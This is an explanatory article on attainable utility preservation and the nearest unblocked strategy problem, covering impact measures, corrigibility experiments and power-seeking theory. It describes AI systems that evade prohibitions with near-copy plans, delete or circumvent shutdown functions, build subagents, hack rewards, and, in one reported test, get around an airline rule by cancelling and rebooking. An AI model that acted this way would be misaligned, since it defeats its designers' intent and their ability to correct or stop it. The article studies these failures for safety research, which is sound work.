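# Attainable utility preservation and the nearest unblocked strategy problem

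## Why forbidding bad behaviours one at a time fails

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for keeping an artificial agent from doing great damage while it pursues an imperfectly specified goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2018. AUP penalizes the agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, rather than listing harms to avoid. The nearest unblocked strategy problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described some years earlier, is a reason to distrust such lists. When designers forbid an AI one bad plan, it tends to find a similar one that the prohibition doesn't cover.

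AUP uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the number, for instance 1 when a box reaches the far side of a room and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *Discounting* makes distant rewards count for less: designers multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected sum of discounted rewards if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

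Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. Yudkowsky writes about utility functions, which score whole outcomes instead of single steps, but his argument applies equally to an agent that maximizes reward.

### The happiness example

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that ranks some plan X highest. A programmer adds a penalty P, meant to cover X and everything like it. The next-best plan may then be X′, the plan most similar to X that does not trigger P.

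In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has the goal of producing human happiness, which it understands as a certain kind of brain state. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages the programmers to add computing power, which lets the AI conceive of a wider range of plans, and problems begin.

| The AI's plan | The programmers' response |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | A penalty of 100 units of utility whenever the AI administers heroin |
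| Give people cocaine | Penalties for each drug on the current schedule of prohibited drugs |
| Research a new happiness drug that is not on the schedule | A penalty for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | The penalty now covers machines in general |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | The penalty now covers all involuntary use of happiness drugs, with room for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
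| Run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use | A penalty for AIs that persuade humans to use drugs |
| Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | None: the AI can now prevent edits |

The AI thinks of cocaine and the new drug only after it gets smarter. It doesn't have to get smarter to think of the machine, the hired humans or the advertising campaign, because each is the best plan left after the latest patch. After the ban on persuasion, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well, until it becomes capable enough to prevent people from editing it.

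Let Uᵢ be the AI's utility function in round i, and let Xᵢ be the best plan it can find under Uᵢ. The humans judge Xᵢ bad, so they add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives a negative score to the plans they meant to exclude. The new utility function is Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ, and the AI chooses a plan that looks acceptable. Then more plans become available to it, and the new optimum Xᵢ₊₁ is nearly the same as Xᵢ, changed just enough to avoid the penalty.

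The story assumes conditions that favour the programmers. They notice every plan before the AI carries it out, and until the end the AI neither deceives them nor resists their edits. Yudkowsky grants that people might survive even the last round if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and accepting corrections indefinitely, but he would not want to rely on that.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains why an AI tends to replace a banned behaviour with a similar one. The AI attempted the banned behaviour because it scored highly, so similar behaviours probably score highly too. One reader replied with a real example, Douglas Lenat's early AI program Eurisko, which several times found a nearby strategy for a naval wargame after the organizers changed the rules. Yudkowsky gives the example of businesses, which often replace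 an outlawed profitable scheme with a near-copy that barely satisfies the law.

### When to expect it

Yudkowsky expects the problem when three conditions hold together, and each condition excludes some programs that contain prohibitions.

This problem arises only if the AI chooses plans by their consequences, or runs some other search with the same effect. If heroin leads to the goal and a penalty blocks heroin, the search will find other ways to reach the goal. A machine that repeats one fixed routine doesn't look for alternatives.

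The domain also has to be rich, meaning roughly that it holds too many possibilities for people to check them all. If an agent plays tic-tac-toe as a purely abstract game and is penalised for taking the centre square, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none works almost like the centre while falling outside the definition of "centre". The chemicals that make a person feel good are too numerous to check this way. Even a board game becomes rich once it takes place in the physical world. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and switching the pieces while nobody is looking.

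The final condition is that the designers lack a complete specification of what they value. The abstract game of chess has far too many positions for a human to identify the winning moves, but programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program, because they can define checkmate exactly. Human values have no such definition. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the word "poisonous", which feels like one simple property but corresponds to a very irregular region in the space of possible molecules. If designers could convey everything they mean by "low-value", the instruction "do X, but not low-value X" would rule out all the bad plans at once. Otherwise, each patch rules out only the bad plans that somebody happened to think of.

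Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives a further reason to expect the pattern. Some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so an AI still has a reason to pursue them after each patch. In its example, the programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it. When they penalize deletion, the AI writes code that reboots it after the shutdown. When they penalize running after a shutdown, the AI builds a subagent, a second machine that pursues its goals while the first is off.

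Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the original article that the argument picked too easy a target. He argued that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes X minus an improvised penalty for known bad cases, because such a design looks doomed from the start. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will end up maximizing something over a rich space of options, whatever their designers call it. He expects that they will, and he took Christiano to expect otherwise. Turner has since moved partly away from the view that agents maximize reward. In a note he later added to his early work, he calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. In his view, reward shapes a model's internal workings during training and need not become the model's goal. If that is right, the happiness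 story does not necessarily describe models trained by reinforcement, and experiments are needed to find out whether they behave this way.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar process with a language model. They simulated real regulations, such as US rules on drug patents, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to score well under them. Whenever the model found an exploit, their system added a written rule against it to the model's instructions and gave zero reward to any later plan that broke the rule. In five environments they continued for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end, and its later plans often kept the old exploit while complying with the wording of the new rules. The institutions were simulated, and many of the machine-written rules banned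 the visible behaviour without addressing the mechanism behind it. The result is therefore better evidence about narrow prohibitions than about well-drafted ones.

A better-drafted rule did work in a case Anthropic reported in November 2025. Its model Claude Opus 4.5, playing an airline's customer service agent in a test, was told not to modify basic economy bookings, a rule that was in the test from the start rather than added as a patch. The model got around it by cancelling and rebooking, or by upgrading the passenger to a cabin class that permitted changes and then changing the flight. It stopped doing so once Anthropic stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent modifications by any route. But an airline booking allows only a few operations, and one sentence about the intended outcome can cover them all.

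In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong proposed that an AI treat specific prohibitions, or patches, as examples and infer the general restriction behind them, so that no one has to write it out. His example is a cleaning robot that is told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. He left open whether rules like "don't vacuum the cat" could ever teach an AI not to imprison small children, or whether it would learn to manipulate the human instead. He later said that he no longer really agreed with the post.

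### From forbidden effects to permitted ones

A *side effect* is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer did not want. In the standard example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The obvious remedy is to penalise each side effect on a list, such as broken vases, scratched floors and injured pets. Each penalty is a term of the kind in the happiness story, and a robot that plans by consequences in an ordinary house meets all of Yudkowsky's conditions. Arbital's *Low impact* adds that such a list gets worse as the AI improves, because a more capable AI can affect things that its designers never thought to include. In a comment on *Low impact*, the author worries more broadly that the process of teaching an AI the whole category of things to avoid will fail, even if the AI extrapolates beyond an explicit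 list.

Designers can instead penalize large effects in general by subtracting an *impact measure*, a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes things, from the agent's reward. Yudkowsky hoped that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core, unlike "avoid bad effects". He also saw that the original problem could recur with impact measures. If the best plan has a high impact, the best plan under an impact measure may be a near-copy whose impact the measure fails to count because of a gap in its definition. Simple measures can fail in other ways too. An AI that must cure cancer while keeping the world close to its default course could score well by killing enough people to hold the death rate constant.

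Yudkowsky wanted AIs to work within a space of strategies that people have approved, instead of an ever-growing space of all possible plans minus the forbidden ones. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains how an AI might learn such a space from examples. Suppose a teacher accepts the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but so does "all primes between 3 and 19", which admits far fewer untested numbers. A conservative learner picks a rule that is both simple and narrow. The hope is that a narrow concept learned from five good burritos would exclude poisoned ones, without a designer having to think of botulinum toxin, ricin and radioactive iodine one by one. Similarly, a conservative planner asked to make a burrito would buy the ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than invent nanomachinery.

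Yudkowsky warned of loopholes here too, since a strong enough search might find the one dangerous item inside a narrow category. He suggested that the AI could flag unusual steps for a user to check, but this brings back the weaknesses of human checking.

In June 2018 Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in *Worrying about the Vase* that nobody can list all the bad things an agent might do. He proposed a whitelist of allowed effects, with a penalty for everything else. The agent divides what it perceives into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one is, say 0.5 for a chair, 0.3 for a phone and 0.2 for a computer. When an action shifts probability from one class to another, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount shifted, unless that change is on the whitelist. Supervisors build the whitelist from recorded examples of acceptable changes. Permission to turn A into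 B does not include permission to turn B back into A.

A list of forbidden harms doesn't stop the agent from causing a harm that was left off it, whereas an omission from the whitelist should only make the agent pass up something useful. In Turner's example, an agent has a can of blue spray paint and must find the shortest path of blue tiles. An ordinary agent may learn to paint the red tiles blue. The whitelisting agent is penalised for doing so, even if nobody foresaw the trick.

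Turner tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, none larger than five squares by five, with a reward for reaching a goal square quickly and no explicit penalty for breakage. An ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelisting agent finished every level and broke nothing, though it failed up to 10 levels as the noise rose. These worlds are much simpler than a real house because they are small and already divided into known objects. The results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they barely address the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

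Turner remained "skeptical of its robustness to scale", and several of the weaknesses he listed are themselves unblocked strategies. An agent could make a forbidden change so slowly that the formula would treat it as noise. If the agent came to see a floor as a collection of separate tiles, pulling the floor apart would no longer change any object's class. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive would incur no penalty, since the object would still be classed as a hard drive. One commenter concluded that the approach might help with housecleaning robots but would probably stop helping at some point before superintelligence, and worried that such work could give people a false sense of security.

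Turner worried most about a problem he called clinginess. An agent penalised for every unlisted change has a reason to stop other people from causing such changes, or to freeze the objects around it in their current state. He could not see how to separate the agent's own effects from everyone else's, and he considered this a gap in every existing impact measure. By September 2018 he had decided that the mistake was to define impact as effects on the world at all.

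## The AUP penalty and what the experiments found

Turner's new starting point was that impact is a change in an agent's ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip has little impact because the agent can still do almost anything else with its remaining time and energy, while turning the planet into paperclips has an enormous impact because hardly any other goal remains within reach. Turner uses the term *attainable utility* for how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation if it tried its best. An AUP agent loses reward when an action changes its attainable utilities, regardless of which objects the action moved or broke.

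The 2018 version of the penalty covered every goal that a computer program can express, with more weight on simpler ones. No real system could consider all of these goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019; final version 2020) replaced it with a penalty that an agent can learn from a short list of goals.

Turner and his co-authors treat writing a reward function as a repeated exchange. Designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, the designers correct the mistakes they notice, and the agent optimizes the corrected version. Yudkowsky's happiness example follows the same cycle, but his programmers hope each time that the latest patch will be enough. Turner and his co-authors assume that the reward function will be wrong, and they want the agent to leave the world in a state where a corrected agent could still do well. Designers can redirect a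 factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but if it breaks expensive equipment, correcting its reward function does not repair the equipment.

### The formula

The designers supply a *primary reward* R for the task and a set of *auxiliary rewards*, further reward functions that serve only to compute the penalty. Each auxiliary reward has its own Q-values, written Qᵢ. The agent must also have a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing, written ∅. Three formulas then define AUP:

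Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

For each auxiliary goal, the penalty compares how well the agent could do after the action with how well it could do after the no-op. It adds up the absolute differences and divides the sum by the scale, which is the total the agent could attain across the auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. This makes the penalty a proportion, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change it. The weight λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task, and loosely reflects how strongly the designers suspect that R is wrong.

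In a small example, simplified from one in Turner's 2018 proposal, an agent stands next to a paint bucket and a closet with a one-way door. It earns a primary reward of 1 for knocking over the bucket and painting the next square. It also has four auxiliary goals, and after a no-op it could still fully achieve any one of them.

| | Do nothing | Paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value for "square painted" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
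| Q-value for "square unpainted" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q-value for "in the closet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-value for "out of the closet" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Primary reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AUP reward with λ = 0.67 | 0 | 0.83 | −0.34 |

With a scale of 4, painting gives 1 − 0.67 × 1/4, or about 0.83, and entering the closet gives 0 − 0.67 × 2/4, or about −0.34. The agent therefore paints the square and stays out of the closet. The designers did not have to label either act as harmful, because the penalty depends on what the agent can no longer do afterwards. But the penalty only lowers the score of an irreversible act. If paint on the floor were a harm that the designers had overlooked, this agent would still paint the square unless λ were above 4.

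### Baselines and the direction of change

The formula compares the result of the agent's action with a *baseline*, which here is the result of the no-op. If the baseline were the starting state instead, the agent would be penalized for every change since the start, including the movement of a clock's hands, and would have a reason to prevent change. Turner had encountered this problem, called clinginess, in his whitelisting work.

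Another alternative is to compare against the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent is then not penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, but it may have a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. In the comparison world the vase is broken, so the robot is penalized for as long as the real vase stays intact. Its best plan may be to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away.

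AUP uses *stepwise inaction*: at every step, the agent compares acting now with doing nothing now, starting from its current situation. Once the vase is safe, leaving it alone incurs no penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that baselines in side-effects research are reference points for measuring impact rather than standards of good performance. AUP does not penalize an agent for doing nothing, even when that is a serious mistake.

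AUP's other design choice is to penalize gains in ability as well as losses. *Relative reachability*, an impact measure that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes an agent only for making states of the world harder to reach. Penalizing gains looks odd at first, since nobody minds an agent getting better at the right task.

AUP penalizes gains in attainable utility as well as losses to discourage a robot from avoiding shutdown. Suppose a robot predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can't achieve any goal, so its attainable utilities after the no-op are close to zero. If it hides in the factory, they stay high. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply to hiding, but AUP penalizes hiding because it changes nearly every attainable utility. When the operators don't plan to switch the robot off, AUP also discourages it from switching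 itself off, because that would be a large loss.

The single-step formula only partly captures this, because a Q-value assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step onwards. A robot with two steps to disable its off-switch can do nothing now and disable it at the next step, so the Q-values of disabling it now and waiting barely differ. Turner and colleagues work through a case where the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would have made the penalty 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount they used in their experiments.

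The remedy is to compare longer sequences. The agent simulates the action followed by several no-ops, then simulates only no-ops over the same number of steps, and compares the Q-values at the end of each. The robot is still running at the end of the first sequence and shut down at the end of the second, so the penalty is large. The agent can do this only if it has a model that predicts what will happen.

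### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny environments where an agent moves one square at a time for at most 20 steps. The agent earns a primary reward of 1, usually for reaching a goal square. Each world has one possible side effect that the reward function leaves out. The researchers took 2 points off the agent's score for causing it, but the agent never saw this deduction. They used 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning random numbers between 0 and 1 to the states of the world, so the rewards carried no information about crates, people or vases.

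The full AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. The researchers compared it with an ordinary Q-learner, with relative reachability, and with versions of AUP that each changed one design choice. They also tested a model-free version, which learned by trial and error and could compare only single steps.

| World | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
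| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary Q-learner |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth | Ordinary Q-learner |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch in order to reach the goal | Ordinary Q-learner, relative reachability, model-free AUP, starting-state AUP, decrease-only AUP |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the conveyor belt | Relative reachability, AUP with the never-acted baseline |
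| Interference | Stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person | Starting-state AUP |

Full AUP had the best outcome in every world. In Correction this meant leaving the switch alone, shutting down and never reaching the goal.

Decrease-only AUP and relative reachability failed Correction because avoiding shutdown did not lower any of the values they tracked. Model-free AUP failed because of the delay problem. It could not look past the next step, when it would still have time to disable the switch. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those settings it never finished a task by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing, so the penalty equals the whole scale and the AUP reward is 1 − λ. Designers can therefore set λ cautiously by starting high, where the agent does little, and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

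The ordinary learner passed Offset and Interference because it had no penalty to reduce. Those two worlds test whether an impact measure creates bad behaviour, and some of the measures did. In Offset, two agents collected the reward for saving the vase, then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. This is a small example of a nearest unblocked strategy, since the plan satisfies both the reward and the penalty while defeating the purpose of each. Stepwise inaction prevents this particular strategy, but the problem was already known, since the vase and conveyor belt came from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 work on relative reachability.

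The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary rewards were enough for the penalty to work. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, designers would have to generate an enormous number of random goals before one resembled the true objective. But a crate wedged in a corner rules out many arrangements of the world, and almost any random reward function will give a high score to some of them.

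These tests are more informative about the two design choices than about attainable utility itself. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five worlds if it used stepwise inaction and penalized changes in both directions, but they did not test that version. They thought AUP's advantages would appear outside these tests. Relative reachability needs an estimate for every pair of states, which soon becomes impractical, while AUP needs one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal.

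Designers could also choose auxiliary goals relevant to the task. In the paper's example, an agent first learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. When it moves on to a more ambitious job, a penalty based on the Q-values from its earlier training would discourage it from breaking vases, leaving messes or interfering with the equipment, without anyone having to list those harms individually.

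### A larger test in SafeLife

The gridworlds had a few dozen states each. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports a harder test that he, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli first published in 2020. They used SafeLife, a set of environments that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has, and a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. SafeLife levels have billions of possible states.

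The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Its reward function ignored green patterns, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. A score of zero meant the agent had disturbed no green patterns, and each disturbed pattern added about 4.

Random reward functions over so many possible observations would have been too hard to learn. Instead, the researchers collected observations while the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress each observation into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for that reward and the last 3.9 million training on the AUP reward, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. This version of the formula averaged the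 penalty over the auxiliary rewards and dropped the scale.

The experiments mainly compared AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. AUP used the same algorithm with the penalty added.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
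| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks and lost reward on only one. The researchers also tried a cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. With this method, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP on two of the tasks where the surroundings stayed still, but it earned less reward. When yellow cells kept appearing, it usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. AUP left the agent freer to work because it only lightly penalizes changes that the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate that it could put back.

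The size of the improvement depends on the setup. The agents were tested on the same levels they trained on, usually in sets of eight. In separate runs on the easier building task, AUP with its default settings earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half the side effects, a smaller reduction than in the table. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even when every episode used a new level, AUP's worst configuration caused fewer side effects than PPO.

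It is less clear why AUP worked. It did well with one auxiliary reward but poorly with more than two, whereas extra auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds. If the penalty works by protecting a wide range of goals, adding goals should not make it worse. Turner suggests that destroying a pattern reduces what the agent can attain for most goals, so any single goal is enough to detect the loss, but this does not explain why AUP did badly with four or eight. He also suspects that the penalty helped the agent learn its main task, since AUP learned some tasks faster than PPO once the penalty began. The SafeLife results are therefore good evidence that AUP can reduce disturbance in a complex simulated world, but weaker evidence for the theory behind it.

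### What later work has done with AUP

Turner went on to ask exactly what problem a method like AUP solves. He imagined an agent that starts out uncertain about its objective and has a fixed probability p of learning the true one at each step. Until then, its best policy is to maximize

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

with future rewards discounted by (1 − p)γ at each step. Here E is an average over the objectives the agent considers possible, and V*(s) is the most discounted reward it could collect from state s under a given objective. The first part favours doing well now, and the second favours being in a good position once the true objective arrives.

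The 2019 paper argued informally that an agent should preserve its options, and this gives a precise reason to do so. It gives no reason to penalize gains in attainable utility, which an agent that maximizes R′ would favor. Turner warns that such an agent may prevent people in its environment from correcting it. In the model, the correction always arrives, so the agent cannot block it.

An experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) showed what can go wrong when low impact is the only safeguard. Its gridworlds were based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent received a reward for reaching a goal quickly and, in some versions, a side-effect penalty computed from the Q-values of random rewards, much as in AUP. When no one was in danger, the penalty raised the share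 of vats left intact from 4% to nearly 100%.

In a similar world with a person trapped in a vat, the agent without the penalty rescued the person 99% of the time, but only because the vat blocked its path. With the penalty, it rescued the person 0.3% of the time. Tong and colleagues then added a reward based on the trapped person's situation, which the agent estimated by imagining itself in that position, and the rescue rate rose to 99.8%. This kind of impact penalty discourages large good changes as well as large bad ones, so the agent needs another reason to make the good ones.

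*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes AUP one part of a design for *corrigible* agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. The agent has five utility functions, in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The functions are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a violation higher on the list.

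The low-impact part extends AUP to an agent that cannot observe the true state of the world and has only probabilities over what it might be. The penalty is the average change in the auxiliary scores it expects:

(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|

Here k is the number of auxiliary functions uᵢ, S is the unknown state, b is the agent's belief before the action and b′ is its belief afterwards. In the basic, one-round version of the problem, these functions score states directly instead of through Q-values. Nayebi proves that the best policy in this version is to wait for human approval, leave the off-switch working, tell the truth and incur no impact penalty. For longer interactions, he bounds the probability of a violation in terms of how accurately the agent has learned the five functions and how well it plans. Any subagent must inherit the same functions, which the 2019 version of AUP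 did not require.

Nayebi thus gives AUP a narrower role than Turner did. In Correction, the AUP penalty alone had to make the agent accept shutdown, whereas Nayebi assigns that to two functions ranked above it. He acknowledges that his proofs shift the risk of reward hacking to the quality of the learned functions. If the learned impact score did not reflect the irreversible harm a plan would cause, the ranking would not help. For language models, he proposes measuring impact as a distance between the model's internal representations. He reports that this works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that such models process), but says that agents using tools for hours will need richer training data.

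## Turner's case for penalizing power instead of listing side effects

Experiments in gridworlds and SafeLife levels cannot show whether AUP would restrain an agent far more capable than its designers. Turner makes a separate argument about such agents in *Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated essays he published as TurnTrout and finished in 2020.

Turner begins with how earlier impact measures fail. Designers pick a kind of physical change, such as broken objects or moved particles, and penalize it. He draws the result as a robot surrounded by laser tripwires. The designers hope that any plan with a large effect on people has to cross a beam, but the robot has as much reason as before to get past the beams. "In a sense, the agent is still trying to sneak by the restrictions", he writes, and nobody can tell in advance whether a gap remains. He thinks that even an agent that truly minimized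 physical change would probably cause a catastrophe.

This is close to Yudkowsky's problem, and Turner had Yudkowsky's standard in mind. Turner's 2018 proposal opens with a sentence from Arbital's *Safe impact measure*, which requires that no clever strategy let an advanced agent cause a kind of change that the measure misses. The original sentence lists the nearest unblocked strategy among the pressures a measure must withstand, but Turner's quotation has an ellipsis at that point. Since he still adopted the requirement, it seems fair to read his argument as an answer to the problem.

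The argument has four steps:

1. An event is a big deal when it changes what agents can achieve, however much or little it changes the physical world.
2. Agents with badly specified goals cause catastrophes mainly because power helps them reach those goals.
3. An agent that loses reward for gaining power therefore has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, and no reason to look for a way round the penalty.
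4. Catastrophic plans need far more power than useful ones, so a penalty that starts out severe and slowly eases will allow a useful plan first.

### Impact happens to agents

Turner asks readers to imagine someone jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach, an enormous physical change that matters to no one. Losing your keys, failing a critical test and swallowing a pill that makes murder seem acceptable each matter a great deal but hardly change which objects exist. His own whitelisting method, which tracked changes in objects' classes, would have scored all three as minor.

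Turner also argues from *ontology*, a person's picture of what the world consists of. A $20,000 bonus feels equally important whether or not you know about quarks. He concludes that people judge impact by asking how an event changes their ability to get what they want, and he is 95% confident in this theory. If he is right, an impact measure doesn't need a human-like concept of a vase, because the agent can look at its own abilities instead. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that he wanted an agent that could preserve its ability to do a range of things without knowing the true human goal.

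Several researchers doubted in 2019 that the penalty could so easily leave out the physical world. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that running any important computer program moves air, shifts the weather and eventually changes which children are born. He suspected that the choice of auxiliary goals implicitly brings in a representation of the world. If those goals differ too much from what humans care about, the penalty will either forbid everything or miss the harms that matter.

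Victoria Krakovna, who had proposed relative reachability, expected random goals to depend mostly on things like the positions of air molecules. She thought it might be impossible for a measure to be both useful and truly neutral about human values, but she did not consider neutrality essential. She thought an impact measure was worth having if designing it was easier than teaching an AI everything people value.

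Turner replied by choosing a goal that ignores air molecules. A single auxiliary reward, equal to 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise, might be enough to detect changes in its power. Krakovna agreed that her objection about air molecules did not apply to that goal. Turner also says that the agent can handle butterfly effects without tracking which distant storm it caused, because it only has to track how its own position has changed.

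That answer raises a different problem, which the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out. The theory of impact is about what *humans* can achieve, but the penalty measures what the *agent* can achieve. If a robot smashes an heirloom, the heirloom's owner loses something irreplaceable, but the robot's power barely changes. Turner therefore needs a reason to think that at least the large human losses come with large gains in the agent's power.

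### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner supports penalizing power with the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, which holds that optimal policies for unaligned goals tend to be catastrophic because those goals create incentives to seek power. He calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is an *objective* catastrophe because it destroys this ability for agents with very different goals, including humans, AIs and trout. He thinks most human catastrophes are objective, since people who still have energy, time and resources can usually build something they value.

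The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future. The second is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take that control only to gain power for its own goal. A machine that maximizes paperclips has this incentive because it needs the resources people are using, not because it is hostile to them. Even two agents with identical rewards for their own power would compete, because each could achieve more with the other out of the way.

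Turner also developed a mathematical theory of power-seeking. Turner defines the power available in a state s as the average ability to optimize reward functions R drawn from some distribution D:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect from s under R. The formula subtracts the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. Turner and his co-authors proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have those symmetries.

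Turner concedes that the theorems cover only optimal policies in fully observable environments, assumptions that are unrealistic for real agents. David Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems don't establish the claims needed to argue for an existential catastrophe. Keeping options open in a small mathematical model is indeed very different from disempowering humanity.

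Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most examples of reward hacking in earlier literature are benign. This counts against Turner's conjecture if the conjecture means that unaligned goals usually lead to catastrophe, but not if it means that when they do, power-seeking is usually the reason. The case for AUP depends only on the second claim. Turner also allows for unaligned goals that do no damage, such as a reward function whose only optimal policy is to do nothing.

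He also lists catastrophes with other causes, such as an agent that values harming people for its own sake, or an AI that mismanages a power grid and accidentally triggers a nuclear war. He deliberately leaves out *structural risk*, the danger from many people deploying such systems at once. Paul Christiano's main worry is a structural risk. He expects AI to make the world change faster and faster, perhaps over months or years, until people can no longer steer it, even though no single system has made an unusually large change. AUP would do little to prevent that.

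### Why there should be nothing to sneak past

Suppose an agent's task is to make paperclips, and its best plan is to build factories all over the world. If designers ban building factories, the next-best plan may be to buy existing ones. A penalty on power applies to both plans, because owning the factories gives the agent roughly the same power however it acquired them. More generally, a near-copy of a dangerous plan is also penalized because it keeps the power that made the original dangerous. Turner expects an agent with this penalty to improve paperclip production in some narrow way, without multiplying factories or copying itself.

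A theorem in Turner's 2018 proposal gives this case limited formal support. If an action changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. When the auxiliary set contains every computable goal, as it did in 2018, every helpful action therefore incurs some penalty. But Turner acknowledges that the theorem does not guarantee a penalty large enough to matter. He relies on a looser argument for that, which is that an objective impact should change how well the agent could achieve many simple goals.

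The claim that the agent has no reason to gain power is too strong, because an AUP agent still maximizes its primary reward minus a penalty. If more power would help with the task, a way of gaining power that the penalty undercounts will score better than one it counts in full. Yudkowsky had already warned of such gaps on Arbital.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, raised this objection in Yudkowsky's terms. He wrote that some attempted impact measures had already run into nearest-unblocked-strategy problems, and that the approach does not address the underlying problem because the agent can still search very hard for plans that score well on an inexact measure. He preferred *mild optimization*, in which the agent searches less hard. A mild optimizer might negligently cause a catastrophe that a low-impact agent would try to avoid, but Demski considered negligence the easier problem to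 solve.

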